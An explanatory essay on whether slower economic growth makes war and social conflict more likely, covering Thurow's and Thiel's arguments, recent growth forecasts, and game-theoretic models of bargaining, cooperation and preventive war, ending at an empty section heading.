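# Economic Stagnation and Conflict: Whether Slower Growth Makes War and Social Strife More Likely

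## The argument that a world without growth turns to conflict

Economic growth is the rise over time in what an economy produces. Economists usually measure it as the yearly percentage change in inflation-adjusted gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces. Growth slowed in many rich countries in the 1970s, and since then economists, political scientists and investors have asked what happens to politics when growth stops. A common answer is that social groups and nations become more likely to fight.

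The reasoning borrows a term from game theory. A situation is zero-sum when whatever one party gains, others lose in equal amount. It is positive-sum when all parties together can gain, so that nobody has to lose. Growth makes economic life positive-sum, and the argument concerns what follows when that condition lapses. It has four steps:

1. Growth stops, or nearly stops.
2. One group or nation can then gain only if another loses.
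3. Bargaining hardens, because every proposal now has a loser with a reason to block it.
4. Some disputes that bargaining would once have settled turn violent, inside states or between them.

The second step is close to arithmetic. Suppose two groups each earn 50. If the economy grows by 2%, there are 2 more units to divide next year, and one group can take both without making the other poorer. With zero growth, one group can gain only if the other loses, and if output shrinks by 2%, at least one group must become poorer however they divide it. The fourth step follows much less directly. Fighting is normally negative-sum, meaning that the parties lose in total even if one of them gains. A fixed total gives rivals something to quarrel about, but it does not explain why they would destroy part of it by fighting.

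### Thurow's zero-sum society

Lester Thurow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the best-known early version of this argument in *The Zero-Sum Society* (1980), a book about American politics after a decade of oil shocks and inflation. Thurow argued that because large yearly increases in real income had ended, any important benefit for one sizeable group required an equal sacrifice elsewhere. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books, who had advised earlier governments, recalled that economists used to meet the president to decide, in effect, who should have more.

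Energy policy was one of Thurow's main examples. The country as a whole would have gained from importing less oil, but each way of doing so had opponents, including people who would lose from conservation, lived near new mines or feared nuclear power. Thurow saw inflation similarly, as the product of a contest over a limited total, and every cure meant holding down somebody's income. According to the London Review of Books, he thought the country could not solve its economic problems unless it could say "whose income ought to go down".

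In this argument, slow growth also reinforces itself. Growth requires what Thurow called disinvestment, which means closing obsolete plants and moving workers out of dying trades. Groups strong enough to block their own losses therefore hold back growth, and slower growth makes the next loss harder to accept.

It is less clear how literally to take the title. The Texas Observer (1980) quotes Thurow as writing that "the losses will exactly equal the winnings", whereas the London reviewer quotes a milder claim, that most economic problems now have "a substantial zero-sum element". The strict version does not fit the period, since by Thurow's own figures real income per person rose by 16% between 1972 and 1978, about 2.5% a year, after rising by 17% in the previous six years. Reason's *No-Frills Socialism*, a hostile review, repeats the 16% figure but criticizes Thurow for ignoring federal statistics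 that put the average worker's real after-tax pay below its level a decade earlier. If those statistics are right, average income grew while many people got none of the growth, which is a problem of distribution.

The milder claim holds up better, because slower growth makes losers harder to compensate well before growth reaches zero. If a reform costs one group a sum equal to 1% of national income, an economy growing at 2% a year takes about six months to produce enough extra output to make up the loss. At 1% growth it takes a year, and at 0.5% it takes two years, while others with claims on that output have to wait.

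James Carney, a lawyer at United States Steel, doubted that growth had much to do with the stalemate. In *The Mathematics of Liberalism*, Carney (1981) pointed out that politics has always been zero-sum to some degree because it decides who gets what. Carney blamed the stalemate on the spread of organised interest groups and the decay of party machines, which had once assembled majorities. Carney thought Ronald Reagan's early success in Congress proved that a determined coalition could still impose losses. This is a fair objection to the strong form of the third step, since the economy had not sped up before the deadlock broke.

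Thurow's argument mostly ends at that third step, paralysis. In one passage that Carney quotes, Thurow goes further and warns that people "with nothing to lose" could easily disrupt a complex economy. Carney replies that people whose basic needs are met do have something to lose, and that revolutionary leaders tend to come from the middle class.

### Thiel's version

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, argues that a lack of growth leads to violence. He made the case most fully in a 2019 conversation with Eric Weinstein, who then worked for him. In his account, legislators write complicated laws by trading favours, which works while the economy is growing because they can give something to everybody. Once growth stops, each favour comes out of somebody else's share and the trading no longer works. Thiel said that parliamentary government has existed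 for some 200 to 250 years, a period of rapid growth. He described the 1930s as the bad experiment, when growth stopped and political systems became fascist or communist.

Thiel suspects that "our kind of government" cannot work if growth does not return. He thinks a world without growth would be either much more violent or much more deformed. States may use more violence against their own citizens, or there may be "more zero sum wars globally". Or societies may keep people quiet in some unhealthy way, such as by having everyone smoke marijuana all day, which was his example.

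Thiel conceded that growth does not solve every problem and that a society can grow very fast and still be violent. He called growth "our only chance", so he treats it as necessary for a good future but not sufficient. A society that stayed free and peaceful through decades without growth would therefore refute his claim, but a violent boom would not.

The 1930s support the argument less than they seem to. Output in the United States fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, so the decade offers little evidence about economies that stop growing without shrinking. Germany fits Thiel's account well, but Britain, the United States and the Scandinavian countries remained democracies through the depression. Russia had turned communist in 1917 and Italy fascist in 1922, before the depression began.

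Thiel's fourth step draws on René Girard, a French thinker who taught him at Stanford. Girard held that people copy one another's desires, and so come to want the same things and fight over them. On this view, violence is always a threat, and growth helps keep it in check. But growth would relieve only some of these rivalries, since much of what people covet because others covet it, such as rank or high office, does not become more plentiful when incomes rise.

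Thiel said in UnHerd's *Peter Thiel on the dangers of progress* (2022) that most institutions depend on growth, and that when it stops "they lie and they become sociopathic". His example was the university, where student numbers keep rising while paid posts shrink and colleagues turn on each other. The Harvard Salient (2026), a student magazine, put to him the economist Joseph Schumpeter's argument that innovation displaces established interests, which then organise against capitalism. On that reasoning, stagnation ought to be calm and growth turbulent. Thiel replied that inequality in the United States rose only a little from 1945 to 1968 and much more in the slower decades since. He added that it matters little who inherits existing wealth when growth is fast, because most wealth has yet to be made, but that when growth is slow, inheriting becomes the main way to get rich and people resent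 those who do. Researchers could test this inheritance mechanism. The inequality figures are, as Thiel himself says, a correlation, and trade, taxes and the demand for skills all changed over the same decades.

### Distinctions that decide what counts as evidence

Thurow and Thiel both write of growth stopping, yet both describe an American economy that kept growing. Here, stagnation means growth in output per person at or near zero for a decade or more. A slowdown is a lasting fall to a lower but positive rate, and a decline is shrinking output. The argument's second step follows from arithmetic only in stagnation and decline. In a slowdown everyone can still gain, so conflict would have to come from disappointment or from the difficulty of compensating losers. If violence turned out to follow declines but not slowdowns, the cause would be loss, which would weaken the argument that an end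 to growth is enough to cause conflict.

Small differences in the growth rate compound over time. The number of years an income takes to double is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, so it doubles in about 35 years at 2% a year and about 70 years at 1%. Over a lifetime of 70 years, 2% growth makes people four times as rich as their grandparents were, while 1% growth makes them twice as rich. Neither economy is zero-sum, but parents can promise their children more at the higher rate.

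A country's growth rate is also separate from its level of income, since a rich country can stagnate while a poor one grows at 6%. If poor countries have more civil wars, that is evidence about income levels. It supports the argument about growth only if, among countries with similar incomes, those growing more slowly also have more civil wars.

Total output and output per person can also diverge. If output and population both grow by 2%, output per person doesn't change. If the population shrinks while total output stays the same, output per person rises. Citizens' grievances should track output per person, or better still the incomes of ordinary households, while military strength depends more on total output. How well GDP measures that total is also disputed. Thiel told UnHerd that GDP exaggerates progress when a parent takes a paid job and hires someone to mind the children, because it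 now counts work that was previously done at home without pay. Thurow's reviewer in The New York Review of Books suspected that the accounts of the time understated progress, because they left out the benefits of cleaner air and water.

The effect of slower growth on relations between states depends largely on whether growth slows everywhere or in one country. If two equal powers grow at 5% and 2% a year, after 20 years the faster one is about 1.8 times the size of the slower. If both lose two percentage points, falling to 3% and 0%, the ratio after 20 years is still about 1.8. A uniform slowdown therefore hardly alters the power shift, the change in the two states' relative strength. If only the faster state slows, to 2%, the power shift disappears. A slowdown in one country can thus create a dangerous shift or remove one, depending on which country slows. The political scientist Michael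 Beckley studies national slowdowns, in great powers whose rapid rise has lost pace, whereas writers who ask whether a permanent end to growth would raise the risk of catastrophe consider a global one.

People also act on what they expect. A government may start a preventive war while its economy is still booming because it expects to be weaker later. Thiel told The Harvard Salient that budget deficits and student debt both presuppose a lot of future growth, which means trouble could come when the forecast changes rather than when output does. Expectations can also differ sharply from current figures. Lichtenberg (2026), in *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a ‘lost decade’*, reports that the bank's economists also think artificial intelligence, clean energy and regional trade could make the 2030s far better. Testing this part of the argument requires forecasts, surveys and leaders'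 private papers, because GDP series compiled afterwards do not record what anyone believed at the time.

Finally, Thiel groups together state repression, failing legislatures and world war, but different people bring these about for different reasons. The economist Benjamin Friedman argues that stagnant living standards make democracies less tolerant, and he could be right even if growth had no effect on war between great powers. Growth could also affect such wars even if Friedman were wrong.

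### How fast economies are growing now

The latest forecasts show world growth slowing. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The World Bank's June forecast was 2.5%, after 2.9%, according to Xinhua's *World Bank lowers 2026 global growth forecast to 2.5 pct* (2026). Much of the gap arises because the IMF's headline figure weights economies by output adjusted for local prices, which gives fast-growing poorer countries a larger share, while the World Bank uses market exchange rates. At market exchange rates, the IMF's April *World Economic Outlook* (2026) also put 2025 growth at 2.9%.

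| Yearly growth in total output | Earlier average | IMF forecast for 2026 | World Bank forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 3.4% (IMF, 2007–16); 3.2% (World Bank, 2010s) | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| United States | about 2.4% (2010s) | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Euro area | about 1.4% (2010s) | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| China | about 7.7% (2010s) | 4.5% | – |

The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2025) put average world growth in the 2020s at 2.5%, the slowest of any decade since the 1960s. The bank also estimates that the world's potential growth, the fastest pace an economy can sustain without raising inflation, fell from 3.6% a year in the 2000s to 2.8% in the 2010s. The World Bank (2026) projects about 2.2% for the 2020s. Comparing whole decades makes the slowdown look slightly larger than it is. The IMF estimates that world growth at market exchange rates averaged only 2.4% over 2008–17, a period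 that includes the financial crisis, so growth in this decade is not much different from that of the recent past.

The national slowdowns happened at different times. American growth averaged about 4.5% a year in the 1960s and has changed little since the 2010s. China grew by roughly 10% a year in the 2000s, and its growth rate has since fallen by more than half. Anyone who expects slower growth to bring conflict has to specify which slowdown they mean and how long afterward the conflict should come.

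None of these four rows shows stagnation. World output per person in 2025 was 10% above its level just before the pandemic, according to bbc.bm (2026). That is growth of about 1.6% a year, which would double incomes in about 44 years. Latin America is closer to stagnation. Output per person there grew by 0.8% a year in 2008–17 and by about 0.7% a year from 2018 to 2025, calculated from the yearly figures in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026).

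Lichtenberg reports that half of all fragile and conflict-affected states will be poorer at the end of 2026 than they were before the pandemic. This does not by itself show that stagnation causes conflict, because conflict can also cause stagnation. The World Bank cut its 2026 growth forecast for the Gulf countries to nearly zero, compared with growth of 3.9% the year before, because of the war in the Middle East. A study that simply matched growth and war year by year would count the Gulf in 2026 as a case of stagnation leading to conflict.

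## Models of bargaining and cooperation when the economy grows or stands still

In game theory, a relationship is zero-sum only if every outcome the parties could bring about now gives them the same total. An economy can stand still for decades without coming close to that condition. The claim that one party in a stagnant economy can gain only at another's expense is based on comparing this year's incomes with last year's, not on comparing the outcomes that are possible now.

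Two countries can gain from trade every year even if neither economy grows. Suppose that a day's work produces two sacks of wheat or one bolt of cloth in country A, and one sack or two bolts in country B. Each country has 100 days of work a year and never becomes more productive. If each splits its time evenly and they do not trade, A has 100 sacks and 50 bolts, and B has 50 sacks and 100 bolts. If A grows only wheat, B weaves only cloth and they swap half of what they make, each has 100 of both. Repeating this every year produces no growth, but A would lose 50 bolts a year by breaking off trade and B would lose 50 sacks.

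War between rivals in a stagnant economy would still be negative-sum. Armstrong and Quah (2023), in *Economics for the Global Economic Order*, argue that the same is true of much of today's rivalry between great powers, since a trade war or a military confrontation can leave every side poorer. Rivals therefore still have a good deal to gain from peace, and the harder problem is explaining why they would fail to secure it.

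### Fearon's bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon put this problem into a simple model. Two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide, such as territory, with a total value of 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B does with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount a and B an amount b, both measured as fractions of the prize.

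War is then worth p − a to A, so A prefers any larger share to fighting. War is worth 1 − p − b to B, so B prefers any settlement that leaves A with less than p + b. Any division that gives A between p − a and p + b is therefore better than war for both sides. This bargaining range has width a + b, the combined cost of the war.

In Fearon's example, two sides are dividing $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all, so war is worth an average of $30 to each. Any split that gives each side more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting.

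The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory and both sides know there is one, that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the prize can be divided. Fearon thought that two problems best explain why rational governments fight anyway. They may misjudge each other because each hides or exaggerates its strength to get a better deal. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which one side cannot guarantee that it will keep the deal later. Unequal growth can create a commitment problem by shifting power, and this kind of commitment problem is the usual explanation of preventive war.

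The basic model has no growth rate, but it is easy to add one by letting the prize grow. The result then depends on whether the costs of war grow with the prize.

| Prize | Cost of war to each side | Value of war to each side | Shares that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $20 | $30 | 30% to 70% |
| $200 | $20 | $80 | 40% to 60% |
| $200 | $40 | $60 | 30% to 70% |
| $50 | $20 | $5 | 10% to 90% |

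As a share of the prize, the bargaining range stays the same if the prize and the costs of war both stay constant or both double. It narrows if only the prize doubles, and widens if the prize shrinks while costs stay the same. This is close to the opposite of what Thurow and Thiel suggest, although the range never closes as long as war costs something.

A narrower range matters most when the two sides disagree about who would win. They cannot settle if their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 + a + b. In the $100 example that limit is 140%, so two governments that each give themselves a 65% chance of winning can still reach a deal. If the prize doubles while each side's costs stay at $20, the limit falls to 120% and they can no longer reach one.

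In this model, whether growth makes war more or less likely depends on what is growing. If an oil field's value rises faster than the cost of seizing it, war over it becomes more likely. If two economies boom while the island they dispute is worth no more than before, each has more trade and industry to lose, and the bargaining range widens. Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the possible gains, so they are large when there is little worth winning, even if the fighting would do little damage. An end to growth would stop the costs of war from rising further but would not reverse earlier increases.

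### Cooperation over time

Growth is more likely to matter when no court or police force can enforce a deal and each party must find it worth keeping year after year. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of two states that leave each other's spy satellites alone because each would retaliate if the other shot one down. Such a threat works only if both states care enough about the future. Growth makes the future stakes larger relative to the present ones, so it should make such deals easier to sustain.

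The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each year two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and four letters describe what a player can earn:

- T, the temptation, is the payoff for defecting while the other cooperates.
- R, the reward, is the payoff to each when both cooperate.
- P, the punishment, is the payoff to each when both defect.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects.

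The payoffs rank T > R > P > S, so in a single round each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. But if both defect, each gets P, which is less than the R each would get if both cooperated.

The discount factor δ is the weight a player puts on a payoff next year compared with the same payoff today. *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives it as (1 − q)/(1 + r), where q is the chance that the relationship ends before next year and r is the interest rate. If q is 2% and r is 3%, δ is about 0.95. Every payoff is multiplied by 1 + g each year, where g is the growth rate.

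Suppose both players follow a rule known as grim trigger: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. Write x for δ(1 + g), the weight on next year after allowing for growth, and assume x is below 1 so that the sums are finite. A player who always cooperates expects

R + xR + x²R + … = R/(1 − x).

A player who cheats now collects T once and P in every later year, which is worth

T + xP + x²P + … = T + xP/(1 − x).

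Cooperation lasts if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − x gives R ≥ (1 − x)T + xP, which rearranges to

δ(1 + g) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is the ratio of the immediate gain from cheating to the difference between the temptation and punishment payoffs. The higher this ratio is, the more the players must care about the future for cooperation to last.

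Take T = 26, R = 2, P = 1 and δ = 0.95. The threshold is 24/25, or 0.96.

| Growth rate | δ(1 + g) | Value of cooperating | Value of cheating | Cooperation lasts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.950 | 40.0 | 45.0 | No |
| 1% | 0.9595 | 49.4 | 49.7 | No, narrowly |
| 2% | 0.969 | 64.5 | 57.3 | Yes |

In this model, an end to growth destroys cooperation even though the players' character and patience have not changed. Cooperation already fails once growth drops below about 1.05%, when both players are still getting richer every year. A slowdown can therefore do the same damage as stagnation, even if the economy has not become zero-sum.

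The level of income, by contrast, does not affect the threshold. Doubling T, R and P leaves it at 0.96, so two rich stagnant countries are no better at keeping this agreement than two poor ones.

The example is extreme. Cheating brings in 24 more than cooperation in the first year, while cooperation afterwards is worth only 1 a year more than mutual defection. Theorists usually add a condition, which *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) states as 2R > T + S, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Here it requires S to be below −22. A successful surprise attack might have payoffs like these, with an enormous prize for the attacker and ruin for the victim, but a broken tariff agreement would not.

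The payoffs in this example are unusual, as a common scale shows. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) rescales the game so that mutual defection has a payoff of 0 and successful cheating a payoff of 1. Mutual cooperation then has a payoff of (R − P)/(T − P), which is 0.04 in this example. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) puts several well-known versions on the same scale, and the one that Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton made famous in 1981 comes out at 0.5. With those payoffs and δ = 0.95, cooperation would survive even if every payoff shrank by 47% a year. In the first example, a fall in growth from 2% to zero breaks cooperation only if δ is between about 0.941 and 0.96. More patient players cooperate even without growth, while less patient players don't cooperate even when growth is 2%.

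Two changes to the assumptions have opposite effects. The first is to assume that cooperation causes the growth, so payoffs stop growing after a betrayal. Cheating is then worth 45 at any growth rate, and growth of about 0.6% is enough to keep the peace. The second is to let interest rates fall along with growth, as they often do. If growth falls from 2% to zero while interest falls from 3% to 1%, δ rises by almost enough to offset the slower growth, and cooperation is about as secure as before.

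How much people value extra income when they are already well off matters even more. The calculation so far treats one more unit as equally valuable to rich and poor. Suppose instead that utility is the logarithm of income, so that every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction. Growth then adds t × ln(1 + g) to a player's utility in year t, whether or not anybody has cheated. The same term appears on both sides of the comparison and drops out, which leaves

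δ ≥ (ln T − ln R)/(ln T − ln P).

In the example, the threshold is now 0.79, because a windfall of 26 is less tempting when most of it adds little satisfaction. With δ at 0.95, cooperation lasts at any growth rate.

If extra income loses its value faster than it does with logarithmic utility, growth makes cooperation harder. When utility is −1/income, for example, the weight on next year becomes δ/(1 + g), which at 2% growth is 0.931 instead of 0.95. People who expect to be much richer later have less to fear from a punishment that arrives later. The general formula for the weight is δ(1 + g)^(1 − γ), where γ measures how quickly extra income loses its value. It is 0 in the first calculation, 1 with logarithms and 2 here. Economists who model households often set γ at 1 or above, which would mean that growth either has no effect on cooperation or harms it. But a government that turns output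 into weapons may value the hundredth unit nearly as much as the first, so the calculation with γ = 0 could fit states better than citizens.

### Collusion and tariffs

Economists worked out much of this logic for price-fixing firms, which cannot take each other to court for breaking an illegal agreement. In the simplest case, two firms share a monopoly profit equally. If one undercuts the other, it takes the whole profit for a year, and then a price war leaves both with nothing. Here R = T/2 and P = 0, so the condition above becomes δ(1 + g) ≥ ½. The firms therefore need less patience to collude in a growing market than in a shrinking one.

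Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, separated present demand from expected demand. In their model, the gain from cheating is largest in a boom, but firms find it hardest to collude in a recession, because they then have little future profit to lose from a price war. At the same level of demand, the price is lower when demand is falling than when it is rising. The two cases differ only in expected demand, so the gap in price comes from expectations about growth.

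Other assumptions can reverse Haltiwanger and Harrington's result that collusion is hardest to sustain when demand is falling. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, found that firms are often most tempted to cheat when demand is high. As Haltiwanger and Harrington point out, today's demand does not help predict tomorrow's in that model, so a boom increases the temptation without increasing the expected punishment. Fabra (2003), in *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, limits how much each firm can produce. If the limits are tight, rivals already working at full capacity in a boom cannot raise output to punish a cheat, and collusion is hardest to sustain in booms. If capacity is ample, collusion is again hardest when demand is falling. For states, the equivalent question is whether growth also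 increases what a government can earn after breaking an agreement.

Growth can also change who the players are. Correia-da-Silva, Pinho and Vasconcelos (2014), in *How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?*, note that a growing market attracts new firms, which make collusion harder. The evidence they review is mixed. One study found more export cartels in growing industries, another found that slowly growing firms have more reason to collude, and a third found collusion easier in moderately growing markets than in stagnant or fast-growing ones.

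Tariff agreements are closer to relations between states. Each government can gain for a while by taxing imports, but its partners can retaliate. In *Protection and the Business Cycle*, Bagwell and Staiger (2003) modelled agreements that last only as long as both sides find them worth keeping. In their model, rapid trade growth during a boom lets governments sustain lower tariffs than they can in a recession. This fits many earlier studies, which reported that protection rises in bad times. In an earlier working paper, Bagwell and Staiger (1995) also found that a rise in trade volume outside a cyclical upswing leads to more protection. A larger volume makes cheating more profitable now, and governments accept it without raising tariffs only if they expect still more trade later.

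These models describe cycles, in which demand falls and later recovers. Permanent stagnation would strain agreements less than a recession does, because players who expect no growth have more future income to protect than players who expect decline. But agreements would not become easier to keep later, because no recovery would follow.

In some models, a more valuable future makes conflict more wasteful. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, analysed a conflict that runs over time and found more waste when resources could grow faster, when the parties started out richer and when they cared more about the future. If what a party wins today improves its position in later contests, it has reason to spend more on winning today when there will be more to win later.

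Fearon's 1998 article describes a related problem in reaching agreements. Before states can enforce a treaty, they usually have to choose among many possible versions, and each government wants the one that suits it. The longer a treaty will last, the more its terms are worth, so both sides have more reason to hold out for better ones. Growth would add to this incentive. With the numbers from the prisoner's dilemma, an extra unit a year that grows with the economy is worth 20 units today at zero growth and about 32 at 2%. Growth can therefore delay an agreement, even though it makes the agreement easier to keep once the parties have signed it.

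### Dividing a budget

Thiel claims that legislators can no longer trade favours once growth stops. This is puzzling if negotiators care only about what they receive, since a total of 102 is no easier to divide than 100. Loss aversion, the common tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, can explain why growth would matter.

Suppose two groups each receive 50 from a budget of 100, and each feels a loss twice as strongly as an equal gain. If the first group takes 2 from the second, the second feels the loss as strongly as it would feel a gain of 4, so it will put more effort into blocking the change than the first will put into winning it. If the budget grows by 2%, the first group can get its extra 2 from the new money, and the second keeps its 50 while its share falls to 49%.

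The second group may still want half of the new money, but missing a gain of 1 hurts it only half as much as losing 1 would, so the dispute is milder. The room for adjustment also grows over time. After ten years of 2% growth, a group's share of the budget could fall from 50% to 41% without the group ever losing a unit. At 1% growth its share could fall only to about 45%, and at zero growth it could not fall at all. This is probably the best formal case for Thiel's view of legislatures and for Thurow's point that slow growth makes losers harder to compensate.

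This conclusion assumes that people judge a loss against last year's income. If both groups expect 2% growth, each counts on 51. Leaving the second group at 50 then feels like a loss of 1, so growth no longer lets one group gain without the other feeling worse off. If the budget unexpectedly stops growing, it is 2 short of what the groups had counted on, and at least one of them must be disappointed. Bargaining would therefore be hardest just after growth stops. Once expectations have fallen, dividing 100 between two groups that each expect 50 is no harder than dividing 102 between two that each expect 51. Growing economies have a lasting advantage only if expectations keep lagging behind incomes, or if people care more about what they already have than about what they were counting on.

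Negotiators may also hold on to their existing shares for strategic reasons. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) studies repeated bargaining, including in legislatures, where past agreements shape what each side gets later. A concession today can weaken a party's position for years, so negotiators may refuse to make one even at the risk of a breakdown that wastes the year's gains. But if the players are patient and lose little by committing to a demand, the model also has equilibria in which both ask for half nearly all the time. Each always demands everything when past bargains don't affect the starting point, so the influence of past agreements can help people share a fixed total.

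Legislative deadlock is still far from violence. The second group in the example can block the transfer without fighting. A civil conflict would put far more than 2 units at risk, so loss aversion should make most people reluctant to fight. But Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who developed the idea of loss aversion, also found that many people would rather gamble than accept a certain loss. Leaders who think this way violate Fearon's assumption about gambling. They may reject a settlement that brings a certain loss and choose a war in which they will probably lose more.

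### Relative gains and rank

If the second group minds that its share has fallen to 49%, growth does not secure its consent. In the 1980s and 1990s, international relations scholars debated whether states care about relative gains in this way. Joseph Grieco held that they do, because a partner that gains more from a deal today may be a stronger enemy later. He wrote a state's utility as V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them.

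Suppose a state values a joint project at its own gain minus k times the amount by which its partner gains more. If the project brings the state 3 and its partner 5, a state with a k of 1 values it at 1 and accepts. With a k of 2, the value is −1, and the state turns down a project that would have made it richer. If growth doubles both payoffs, these values double to 2 and −2, and the decisions stay the same. Such a state can still welcome growth when its partner gains no more than it does. If k is very large, though, the state cares almost entirely about the gap, and the relationship is close to zero-sum however fast both economies grow.

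Duncan Snidal replied that concern for relative gains is a serious obstacle to cooperation mainly when there are only two states. With many states of similar size, two that cooperate both gain on the rest, and a state that refuses falls behind those that accept. On this view, concern for relative gains should hinder cooperation most when two great powers dominate.

*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) traced the concern with relative gains to the circumstances states face instead of to their preferences. In Powell's model, states care only about their own payoffs, but one that gains more than its rival can turn the advantage into military force. If the expected losses from fighting are small enough to make force a real option, cooperation collapses. If they are too large, the gap in gains no longer matters and cooperation becomes possible. Growth could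 help by increasing the losses from war relative to what a state might win, as in Fearon's model. That effect would depend on a country's level of wealth, which determines how much it has to lose, so it could persist after growth ends.

The dispute about preferences may matter less when the parties are dividing a single thing, such as a piece of land. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post, gives the example of a land dispute between China and India. If both accept the status quo, China keeps what it holds and India gets less than it wants, and any goodwill that follows does not change that division. Growth might help the two countries trade concessions on other matters, but they still could not both hold the same land.

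Growth does not ease competition for first place in this way. Armstrong and Quah write that one nation can become number one only if the present holder loses that position, even though both countries could gain from trade and from working together on technology. If economies of 100 and 90 both double, the smaller is still second. The order also stays the same if both stagnate, so a government that cares only about rank has as much reason for rivalry with growth as without it.

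People compete for rank inside countries too, and growth can make this competition fiercer. The economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things that only some people can have, such as top jobs or houses in the best locations. If ten houses overlook a bay and every buyer's income doubles, the buyers bid up the prices and still only ten families get the view. Hirsch thought that people would put more effort into competing for such goods as they grew richer and met their material needs.

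## Models in which expected growth decides between war and peace

Expected differences in growth can lead to war through a commitment problem. A state that expects to become weaker than its rival may prefer to fight while its chances are still good, because it can't rely on the rival's promise not to demand more later.

### When a weakening state attacks

Fearon set out the problem for two states, A and B, that divide a prize worth 1 every year. Each year A demands a share, and B accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole prize from then on. A would win with probability p₁ this year and p₂ in any later year. War costs B a single sum c, and δ is again the discount factor, so a prize of 1 every year is worth 1/(1 − δ) today. The value to B of fighting this year (W₁) or next year (W₂) is

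W₁ = (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c

W₂ = (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c.

Next year A will demand as much as it can without provoking a war, which leaves B with exactly W₂. This year the most A can give up is the whole of this year's prize. The best peace B can hope for is therefore worth 1 + δW₂, and B attacks now if W₁ is larger than that. Substituting the two values and multiplying by 1 − δ gives the preventive-war condition:

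δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose δ is 0.95, so that the prize is worth 20 in all, and war costs each side 4. A's chance of winning is about to rise from 50% to 60%. Fighting now is worth 10 − 4 = 6 to B, and fighting next year is worth 8 − 4 = 4. The most B can get from peace is 1 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.8, so B attacks. Both states would do better with a deal worth 7 to B and 13 to A, since war leaves each with 6, but A would have no reason to keep the deal once it was stronger.

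Fearon stresses that B, the declining state, fears the peace it will have to accept later, not an attack by A. A can therefore sometimes prevent the war by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old diplomatic custom of "compensation," which expected a state that gained territory to let its rivals gain some too, as a way of doing this.

In this example, a rise of only 3.7 percentage points in A's chance of winning makes B attack. Doubling the cost of war to 8 raises that threshold only to 4.7 points, because B's higher costs also hurt it if it waits, since A will use B's fear of them to demand a larger share next year. Patience, which helped sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, makes war more likely here. With less patience (δ = 0.9) and the cost back at 4, A's chance would have to rise by 10 points before B attacked.

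These thresholds also depend on who makes the offers. In the version by Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, the declining state makes them, so it keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. War destroys a fraction d of everything the winner would have received. A very patient state then attacks if

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the rise in its rival's chance of winning. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, Δ has to exceed 25 percentage points. Powell shows that the same principle covers several kinds of conflict, including coups and civil wars: bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the amount that peace saves.

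### Uneven growth and equal slowdowns

Powell mentions unequal economic growth as a possible source of such shifts, but ordinary differences in growth are small by this standard. Suppose each state's chance of winning equals its share of their combined output. If A and B start with equal output, and A grows by 5% while B grows by 2%, A's chance rises from 50% to 50.7% in a year. A would have to grow about 16 percentage points faster than B to gain the 3.7 points in Fearon's version. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) also say that economic shifts large and rapid enough to cause preventive war are exceedingly rare.

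If the balance of power shifts gradually, A can ask for a little more each year and B can give way. Growth is more dangerous if it pays for something that shifts the balance suddenly, such as a new weapon. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon, more cautiously, thinks the preventive motive probably works in combination with other problems, such as misjudging an opponent's resolve.

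If growth slows by the same number of percentage points in both countries, this power shift hardly changes. If both growth rates halve instead, the yearly rise in A's chance of winning falls to about 0.4 percentage points, and if both economies stop growing, it disappears. Countries would therefore have less reason for preventive war if every economy stagnated than they do today, which is the opposite of what Thiel expects.

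B's decision depends on its forecast, which may be wrong. A government that expects its rival to boom may attack even if the boom would never have come. A rival's slowdown reassures other governments only once they notice it and believe it will last.

Powell also describes a separate motive for war that growth can strengthen. Keeping the peace may require both sides to pay for armies indefinitely, and a war that removed the threat would end that expense. Suppose deterrence costs a state 1 this year. With δ at 0.95, the present value of this spending, like that of the gains from a lasting treaty, is 20 at zero growth and about 32 if it grows by 2% a year along with the economy. A state that expects a decisive war to cost 25 would then keep the peace in a stagnant economy but fight in a growing one.

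### Copeland's trade expectations

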